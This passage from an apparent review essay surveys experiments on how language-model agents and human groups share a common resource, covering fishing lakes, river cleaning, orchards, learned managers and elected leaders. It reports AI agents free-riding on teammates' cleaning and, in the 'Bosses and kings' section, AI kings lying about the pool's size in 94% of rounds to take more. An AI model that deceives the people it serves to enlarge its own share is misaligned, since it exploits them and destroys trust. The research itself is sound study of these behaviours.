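Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved much like the weaker models of 2024 and quickly emptied the lake in nearly equal shares. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly combined the largest harvest with perfect equality. GPT-5.4 Mini's agents harvested equal amounts but left 30% of the possible harvest in the lake. Their efficiency is exactly what five agents get by taking the 7-ton minimum every month for a year.

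Mistral Large 3 failed in a different way. Its agents never overfished, so the lake stayed full, but on average more than three of the five dropped out. The lake could have fed all five, so those that dropped out must have caught less than they needed. Agents can therefore become destitute by holding back, even when no other agent takes advantage of their restraint.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, four agents shared a pool of \$120 and could not discuss it. Three other newer models, GPT-5, o3 and Llama-3.3-70B, kept the pool going for all twelve rounds of every run and harvested as much as they sustainably could. Harvests were nearly equal as long as no agent had more power than the others.

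That equality score overstates how equally the agents harvest, because it uses their payoffs. In each round, an agent's payoff is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves in the pool. If the four take \$15 each, each agent earns 5 from its own harvest and 15 from the common remainder, so three-quarters of the payoff is split equally under the rules. If one agent takes \$30 and the others \$10 each, the equality score is 0.75 for the harvests but 0.94 for the payoffs.

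### Free-riding or short-sightedness?

A model that takes too much may be exploiting the others' restraint, or it may be failing to plan ahead. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that helps separate these explanations. Four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) each act as a household that makes electricity by day and needs it at night. They draw on a shared energy reserve that refills fastest when it is partly full. Each agent's only goal is to keep its own electricity on, and the agents can't communicate or see what the others took.

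All three models preserved the reserve when the group's demand was no higher than the reserve's maximum refill rate. When demand was 10% or 20% above that rate, all three drew the reserve down too far, which reduced their later supply. At 20% above, the reserve fell below the level at which it refills fastest within five to seven rounds.

The researchers then calculated what purely self-interested agents would do if they discounted each later round by 5%. Such agents would have preserved the reserve, running it down only if they had cared much less about the future. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the depletion. The models behaved like impatient planners, so improving their foresight might help even if they remained selfish.

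It is less clear whether models that reason at length before acting are more likely to free-ride. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Piedrahita and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models free-rode more in public-goods games and avoided paying to punish others. But the paper's own results with equal agents are mixed. The reasoning model o3 preserved the pool in all five runs, while o4-mini, another reasoning model, did so in only two.

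Rehm found that extended reasoning reduced overuse but made harvests less equal. The lake gradually shrank until it could no longer feed five agents, and the agents could vote on binding laws. Extended reasoning cut the share of months with overfishing from 58% to 35%. The share of runs that lasted all year without anyone starving rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and the Gini index rose from 0.09 to 0.17. In all eleven successful runs, the group had removed some of its members, who then caught nothing more, so the higher inequality came from the group's decision about whom to exclude rather than from free-riding.

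### Cleaning a river with hidden rules

A language model may already have read about a game as simple as GovSim. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues built versions of Cleanup and Harvest with rules that the agents have to discover. An agent in Cleanup makes a cleaning tool by picking up two basic tools in the right order. Only seven of the sixteen possible pairs work, each on a different kind of waste. Dark waste must become medium and then light before it disappears, so cleaning the river often takes several tools.

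Guo and colleagues tested eight models from 2026 in teams of five copies of the same model. Each team plays five trials of up to 400 steps with the same map and rules. The agents can't talk to one another or see one another's scores, but each carries its notes into the next trial. Each agent's stated objective is to eat as many apples as it can.

Most teams earned much more in the second trial than in the first, because they no longer had to search for working tools. For several models, returns then declined again as fewer agents cleaned. Guo and colleagues track this with the effective number of cleaners,

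$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of all the waste that the team cleared. If five agents clear 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 cells, the effective number is 1/0.30, or 3.3. If one clears 80 and another clears 20, it is 1/0.68, or about 1.5. The number fell over the trials for every model but one. The exception was Qwen3.5-4B, whose agents took longer to learn how to make the tools.

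The number can fall because of free-riding or because a team has sensibly divided the work between cleaners and gatherers, so Guo and colleagues also look at how much the whole team cleaned. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning at a high level and their returns held up, which suggests a division of labour. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less in later trials, which suggests free-riding.

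The agents' notes show how the free-riding began. In one trial, a GPT-6-Luna agent ate 39 apples without ever going into the river, while a teammate cleared waste from 49 cells and ate nothing. After a good trial, an agent can easily credit its own gathering, since it sees its apples but not how much the cleaners contributed. One agent concluded, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." If several agents draw the same conclusion, the river fills with waste again.

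Claude Opus 5.5 agents also considered what the others were doing, but they used this to find work the others had left undone. One noted that its teammates were turning dark waste into light waste, and decided to clear the light waste. It gathered apples late in the trial and ate 20.

### An orchard that no team saved

In the *OpenSocialJax* version of Harvest, an apple's colour and ripeness affect both how many points it is worth and how quickly its tree recovers. No team kept the orchard alive for a full trial. Most teams stripped it early in every trial and did only slightly better than a simple program that eats apples as fast as it can. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 lasted much longer, and one of their agents wrote after the first trial, "Never take the last 3 of a patch."

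The Claude agents' restraint did not last either. The orchard survived longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, nearly all the agents concluded that sparing apples was pointless because others would take them. The others were copies of the same model, and most had reached the same conclusion. A group can lose its restraint this way even if every member would have preferred to keep it.

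Claude Opus 5.5 still had the highest average return, 13.5 points per agent, compared with 8.3 to 10.2 for the other models. Its agents ate 72% of their apples at the most valuable stage, compared with 35% to 52% for the other models. Claude's agents had not learned much more about the hidden rules than the others. By the last trial, they had discovered 76% of the apple values, and GPT-6-Sol's agents had discovered 78%.

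Dividing the returns by the points per apple shows that a Claude agent ate about 16 apples and the other agents about 14. Claude's apples were also worth roughly 30% more on average. Most of its advantage therefore came from better timing, and a smaller part from keeping the orchard productive for longer.

### Did the best teams have to give up equality?

In both games, the Claude Opus 5.5 teams had the highest return and one of the most equal distributions. In Cleanup, GPT-6-Sol shared its apples just as evenly but earned much less. In Harvest, inequality was similar for all models other than Claude. Guo and colleagues conclude that efficiency did not reduce fairness.

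The results show that one team can both harvest more and share more evenly than the others. Because they compare different models, though, they don't establish that a team can become more equal without harvesting fewer apples. A more capable team may do better on both measures and still face that tradeoff. To measure it, researchers would have to give the same model different aims, as Gallego did.

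The comparison also rests on little data. Each model played only three episodes of each game, and each episode had a different map and different rules. The five trials within an episode aren't independent, because the agents carry their notes from one trial to the next.

Guo and colleagues' warning about the Gini index of small harvests also applies here. With about 14 apples per agent, as in Harvest, identical agents would have a Gini index of roughly 0.12 from luck alone, so small differences in the index between models could easily be noise.

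### Mixed teams

When different models share a resource, the agents are no longer alike, so equal harvests cannot be assumed. Curvo and colleagues mixed DeepSeek-V3, which manages the lake almost perfectly by itself, with GPT-4o-mini, which empties it in the first month.

| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Months of fishing | Efficiency | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 12.0 | 99.5% | 1.00 |
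| 4 | 1 | 12.0 | 79.9% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.3 | 35.9% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0 | 20.0% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 | 19.7% | 0.81 |
| 0 | 5 | 1.0 | 16.7% | 1.00 |

Equality is highest when all the agents are the same and lowest in the middle of the table. The Schelling diagram of the two-month lake showed the same pattern, with the most inequality when two of the five agents cooperated. Efficiency instead falls steadily as careless agents replace careful ones.

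A single GPT-4o-mini agent did little harm because the others could talk to it in time. In one conversation, it explained that it had caught 20 tons to get ahead and agreed to take 10 from then on if everyone else did the same. The DeepSeek agents fished less when the lake needed to recover. With three or more GPT-4o-mini agents, the first harvest did so much damage that the discussion usually came too late.

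Guo and colleagues put Claude Opus 5.5 in a team with Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6-Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash. In Cleanup, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. The mixed team ate more apples than any team made up of copies of one model, except the all-Claude team. But Claude earned far less than it did among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

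Claude's agent kept cleaning the river even though it had information that one of its neighbours never did. The reason may have been self-interest rather than altruism. In Guo and colleagues' Schelling diagram for GPT-6-Luna, a lone cooperator earned more than an agent in a group of defectors. If Claude's agent predicted that the others would leave the river dirty, cleaning may have been the best way to get any apples for itself.

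In Harvest, the mixed team stripped the orchard as quickly as the weaker teams made up of copies of one model. Claude's return fell to the level of the others. It still chose the most valuable apples but stopped leaving any to regrow, and one of its agents wrote, "Apples held back mostly go to others." Another Claude agent had fired its beam at the rival that was stripping the most patches, but the rival did not stop.

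### What a test with copies leaves out

Two models that perform similarly in groups of their own copies can behave very differently when one agent is replaced by a different model. In the fishing tests of Curvo and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 both had almost perfect scores in groups of their own copies. With one GPT-4o-mini agent in the group, four DeepSeek-V3 agents sustained the fish stock all year in every run. With four GPT-4-turbo agents, the stock collapsed after 3.7 months on average, and efficiency was only 27%. Each figure comes from just three runs, but the difference is very large.

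Testing a model only with copies of itself also hides which models benefit from others' work. In a team of five copies, a model that cleans the river benefits from the cleaning all five do, and a model that never cleans suffers because none of them do. In a mixed team, some agents do the cleaning and others benefit from it. Based on the Cleanup results from both kinds of team, someone who wants the group to do well would choose Claude Opus 5.5. Someone who cares only about their own agent's harvest might prefer a model that does badly among copies but benefits from Claude's cleaning in a mixed team.

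One mixed team per game isn't enough to predict how a model will do with different teammates. Guo and colleagues didn't vary the number of Claude agents, so it is unknown how many it would take to save the orchard. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) uses a more systematic design for a four-player game in which agents choose each round between harvesting and cleaning. It places one agent of each of three types with three agents of each other type, which gives six mixed groups. It also includes three uniform groups and one evenly split group, so researchers can compare how each type does with its own type and with others.

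## Can allocation rules, communication or leaders make harvests both large and equal?

People who share a resource usually preserve it better if they can discuss how to use it. Discussion doesn't always make their harvests more equal, because sometimes only some people harvest less afterwards.

### Talking and monitoring in a virtual fishery

*Extraction Behaviour and Income Inequalities Resulting from a Common Pool Resource Exploitation* (Owusu, Kulesz and Merico, 2019) measured both effects with 126 people in Bremen, Germany. Groups of 7 to 15 fished a simulated stock on tablets for ten minutes, and each participant's pay depended on their catch. Participants could change their fishing effort at any moment rather than in rounds, and each person's catch was proportional to that effort and to the size of the stock.

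Some groups could talk face to face while they fished, and some could see the group's current average harvest, which the researchers call monitoring. Three groups played under each combination. The last column of the table shows each group's average income times 1 − $G$, averaged over the three groups.

| Talking | Monitoring | Average income | $G$ | Income × (1 − $G$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | €9.88 | 0.17 | €8.15 |
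| no | yes | €11.16 | 0.11 | €9.99 |
| yes | no | €14.62 | 0.25 | €11.01 |
| yes | yes | €14.83 | 0.18 | €12.10 |

Communication raised average income by 40% but also raised the Gini index by more than half. Monitoring lowered the index by about a third and had no clear effect on income. Groups with both were about as unequal as groups with neither, though they earned 50% more. Owusu and colleagues conclude that communication reduces inequality when groups combine it with monitoring, but that is true only in comparison with communication alone.

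Silent groups must have had lower inequality than groups that talked because of how hard people fished and when. Nearly everyone in silent groups fished hard, whereas average effort fell in groups that talked, so anyone there who kept fishing hard took a larger share. The researchers instead attribute the low inequality in silent groups to their depleted stock, which left little for anyone to take. But a smaller stock in this fishery shrinks every catch by the same proportion, which doesn't change $G$.

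After fishing, the participants made ten choices about dividing money with a stranger. The researchers used these choices to classify about a quarter of the participants as non-cooperators. In every treatment, the non-cooperators had fished harder and had a higher median income. Owusu and colleagues also report that inequality rises with the ratio of non-cooperators to cooperators, but the correlation across their twelve groups is only about 0.2.

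A group can also try to influence harvests by suggesting a default amount. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) found that an exploitative default made people take more and a pro-social default made them take less. Both effects wore off, the pro-social one faster.

### A manager for the common pool

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which a manager, rather than the players, divides the pool. In each round, each of the four players decides how much of their share to return and keeps the rest as points worth money. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but the pool can't hold more than 200 units. A full pool therefore stays full if the players return at least 143 units, or 71%, which leaves them at most 57 to keep between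 them in each round.

The researchers first tested three fixed rules, all based on one formula:

$$e_i = w\cdot\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\cdot R\cdot\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

Here $e_i$ is the offer to player $i$, $R$ is the size of the pool, and $c_i$ is what the player returned in the previous round. With $w = 1$, everyone gets an equal share, so a player can keep everything and still get a quarter of the pool next time. With $w = 0$, shares are proportional to returns, so a player who returns nothing in one round gets nothing in the next, has nothing to return, and stays excluded. The mixed rule uses $w = 0.5$.

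For comparison, the researchers trained a manager by reinforcement learning. They recorded several hundred games played by other people, trained neural networks to imitate those players, and then trained the manager in games with these networks. Its reward was the total that the players kept over the whole game, with nothing added for equality.

They then recruited 640 new participants, with 40 groups for each rule. The games lasted 40 rounds, although the players didn't know the number.

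| Rule | Games that reached round 40 | Games that reached it with all four players | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned manager | 65% | over a third | just over 0.2 |

Players kept about 150% more in total with the learned manager than under the proportional rule, the best of the fixed rules, and their shares were more equal. The equal and mixed rules produced an even lower $G$, but mainly because most of the pools under them collapsed and left everyone with little.

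### Why sharing raised the total

A large total doesn't require an equal division, because a single player can keep a full pool going by receiving all 200 units and returning 143. But real players don't return exactly the right amount. If the last remaining player gets 200 units and returns 90%, the 180 units would grow to 252, but the pool holds only 200, so 52 are lost and the player keeps 20.

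If the manager instead gives this player 110 units and the other three 30 each, of which they return half, the group returns 144 units. The pool fills up again, and the players keep 56 units in total instead of 20. $G$ for the round falls from 0.75 to 0.05. When the pool is full, including people who return less can therefore raise the total.

In a depleted pool, the same generosity slows recovery. If the pool holds 100 units and the manager gives them all to the generous player, the pool grows to 126. If the manager divides them in the same proportions as before, the pool grows only to about 101.

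The learned manager's policy fits this arithmetic. It divided the pool more equally when the pool was large and was stricter when it was small. Koster and colleagues confirmed this in simulations by giving the manager false information about the size of the pool. The manager typically cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, and then made them a more generous offer to bring them back. They report that bringing excluded players back into a replenished pool moved the average return close to the ideal level.

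Among games that lasted all 40 rounds, those with higher total harvests were more equal under the learned manager (the correlation between total harvest and inequality was −0.5) but less equal under the proportional rule (0.69).

### A simpler rule that people preferred

The learned policy is hard to explain, so the researchers wrote a simple rule that imitates it. It uses the same formula, but $w$ now depends on the pool:

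$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

When the pool is full, everyone gets an equal share. Equal sharing has a weight of only 32% at 190 units and 10% at 180, and below that the division is almost entirely proportional. In simulations, the pool had to be nearly full before equal sharing began, because players who return to a small pool get too little to take part properly.

In a second experiment, the simple rule and the learned manager produced similar totals, but the simple rule's results were more equal. The researchers then trained a new manager on the larger set of human games. In a third experiment, this manager produced a slightly higher total than the simple rule but again had a higher $G$. Players preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand. This preference may be partly because they had received an explanation of how the rule worked, while players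 with the learned manager were told only its goal.

When groups played three games in a row, their totals rose from the first game to the third under the learned manager but fell under the proportional rule.

The results apply most directly to resources that an authority can hand out, such as fishing quotas or loans, because the manager could exclude a player completely by offering nothing. In an open fishery, excluding someone would require stopping them from fishing.

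### Many overlapping pools

Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, simulated 50 individuals in a network. Each individual has a pool that it shares with its neighbours. Cooperators put resources into their own pool and their neighbours' pools. Each pool grows by 50%, up to a limit, and a rule then divides it among its members. Individuals tend to copy neighbours who are doing better, and those with too few resources can't cooperate. The Gini index here measures inequality in the resources individuals have accumulated, not in their latest harvests.

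The two simplest rules failed in the same ways as in the human experiments. With equal shares, cooperation and resources fell almost to zero. With proportional shares, about half the individuals cooperated, and $G$ was about 0.65. A learned planner raised cooperation to nearly 100%, with $G$ about 0.3, in networks where a few hubs have many neighbours. Seven of eight training runs succeeded when the planner first imitated a set of rules that included the pool-dependent rule of Koster and colleagues. No run succeeded without imitation or when the set lacked that rule.

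Oin and colleagues also condensed the planner's behaviour into a simpler rule based on each pool's wealth and the number of neighbours around it. Pools centred on poorly connected individuals sometimes reserve more for those individuals, while pools around hubs share more equally once they are rich. They then tested the learned planner and the simpler rule on new networks for 20,000 steps, a hundred times longer than a training episode. The learned planner deteriorated on two of the four types of network, and inequality rose, but the simpler rule kept cooperation high on all four.

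In the networks with hubs, the simpler rule had a $G$ of 0.28, the same as if everyone cooperated and every pool were split equally. The remaining inequality comes from the network, since a hub belongs to many pools and collects a share from each. To remove it, a planner would have to give hubs less than an equal share of each pool.

### Changing the price of fish

A planner can also change what fishers earn instead of controlling how they fish. *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) simulates a market in which a learning program sets fish prices while the fishers learn how hard to fish. The designer can tune the prices toward several aims, including sustainability, fairness and the welfare of buyers and sellers. When fish were scarce, the learned prices preserved stocks much better than ordinary market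 prices, with almost no loss on the other aims. A government could apply such prices by taxing or subsidising the difference from the market price.

Prices have a limited ability to make revenues more equal. If there is only one kind of fish, a lower price cuts every fisher's revenue by the same proportion and leaves $G$ unchanged, unless it also changes how much each person fishes. With several kinds of fish, a planner could also raise the price of those that poorer fishers catch.

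### Elected leaders

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) extends GovSim to groups of eight language-model agents that share a lake for up to six rounds. In some groups, four of the agents are candidates for leader, with characters ranging from altruistic to competitive. Before each harvest, the candidates propose policies and the other agents vote. The winner sees what everyone harvested, reports on it and opens the discussion, but cannot enforce the policy. Each agent still chooses its harvest privately.

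Across all experiments, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more than groups without leaders, and their lakes lasted 128.6% longer. The next table shows results for GPT-4o agents instructed to be honest.

| Leadership | Total harvest | Rounds survived | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Fixed, cares about the group and itself | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
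| Fixed, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 0.90 |
| Fixed, self-interested | 165 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |

Faulkner and colleagues describe an "Equality Paradox", in which elections improve the harvest but make it less equal. They base this on equality scores of 0.79 with elected leaders and 0.97 with the best fixed leader. (They call these scores Gini indices, but a higher value means more equality.) Elections didn't reduce equality in this test compared with having no leader.

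The candidates' characters explain much of the remaining inequality. Candidates fish whether or not they win. In groups with one candidate of each character, the competitive candidate took about 11 units per round, while the altruistic candidate and the one that cared about the group each took fewer than 5. Equality was 0.91 in groups without a competitive candidate. Groups without leaders had none of these characters, so comparing them with groups that had leaders doesn't isolate the effect of voting.

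A good fixed leader beat elections on both measures, but a group that can't choose its leader may get a competitive one and lose its lake in the first round. Voters mostly avoided that risk by favouring candidates who cared about the group, and competitive candidates often got no votes.

### Laws that the agents write themselves

Rehm gave groups more power than an elected leader has. The agents could write laws as short programs and vote on them, and the game enforced the laws automatically. A law could limit catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel a member. When the lake could feed everyone, self-government raised efficiency from 67% to 76% and lowered $G$ from 0.08 to 0.05, although the drop in $G$ could be due to chance.

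In the shrinking lake described earlier, self-government barely helped, and only 2.5% of groups lasted all year without anyone starving. If the group started with a shared reserve of 100 units, the figure rose to 27.5% (eleven groups), and ten of those groups kept all five members. $G$ stayed at about 0.09. The agents still had to pass laws to distribute the reserve, but they no longer had to choose whom to expel. Letting a single agent enact laws without a vote had no clear effect on survival or equality.

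### Bosses and kings

Leaders can do great damage when they also harvest for themselves and have powers the others lack. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* compares four versions of its \$120 pool. In the first, all four agents choose at the same time. In the second, a boss chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same \$30 limit per round. In the third, a king also chooses last but has no limit. In the fourth, the king also announces the size of the pool and can lie about it. The table gives averages over six language models.

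| Version | Rounds survived (of 12) | Total payoff | Equality of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | 11.5 | \$912 | 0.99 |
| Boss | 8.2 | \$625 | 0.95 |
| King | 4.5 | \$308 | 0.89 |
| King who can lie | 3.8 | \$260 | 0.79 |

The losses of 29% to 86.7% mentioned earlier cover survival, total payoff and efficiency, but not equality. Runs with a boss survived 29% fewer rounds, and the share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds fell by 86.7% with a king who could lie. Kings gave a false figure for the pool in 94% of rounds, and most models understated it, which encouraged the others to take less and left more for the king.

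As before, measuring equality by payoffs in this game understates the inequality in harvests. When GPT-5 played with a boss, for example, the boss took about \$30 per round and each worker about \$9, and the pool lasted all twelve rounds with full efficiency. The equality score was 0.94 for payoffs but would be about 0.72 for harvests. As in the lake with one free-rider, the other agents preserved the resource by taking less to offset the agent that took most.

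With a king instead of a boss, GPT-5's pool lasted less than four rounds. The limit on the leader's harvest therefore mattered more than the advantage of moving last. GPT-4o was the main exception among the six models. Its kings limited their harvests until the final round, every pool survived, and payoff equality was 0.96. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral names made little difference, as GPT-4o still preserved the pool and GPT-4o-mini still emptied it almost immediately.

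The design comes from an experiment that the economists James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker published in 2011. They tested 280 people in groups of four, and each group played once. In one version the \$120 started as common property. In another, each person started with \$30 and decided how much to put into a shared fund. The payoffs were the same in both, but kings took significantly more when the money started as common property. So how people see their claim to a resource can affect how unequally they divide it.

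### Information, power and trust

These mechanisms need different things from a group.

| Mechanism | Information | Power over members | Whom members must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | none | none | one another |
| Monitoring | the average harvest | none | whoever publishes the average |
| Pool-dependent rule | the pool and each member's last return | control of all access | whoever divides the pool |
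| Learned manager | the pool and the history of returns | control of all access | its designers as well |
| Prices | stocks and sales | taxes or price control | whoever sets the prices |
| Elected leader | every member's harvest | persuasion only | the leader's reports |
| Binding laws | harvests and savings | limits, fines, expulsion | the majority |

Communication requires the least to set up and raised income the most among the people in Bremen, but it gave them no way to stop those who kept fishing hard. Monitoring reduced inequality even though it showed only an average and did not identify individuals. Both require less than fines imposed by envious agents or a rota of duties. The fines require each agent to see the others' rewards, and the rota needs some way to make agents turn up.

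The learned manager of Koster and colleagues had at least as much power over its pool as a king, since it set what every player received and could cut anyone off. But unlike a king, who gains from every dollar taken, it had no harvest of its own and was rewarded in training for what the players kept. If an official with a private interest ran the same system, the group would need a way to catch favouritism. The pool-dependent rule makes this easy, because a player who knows the size of the pool and everyone's last return can calculate what each person should get.
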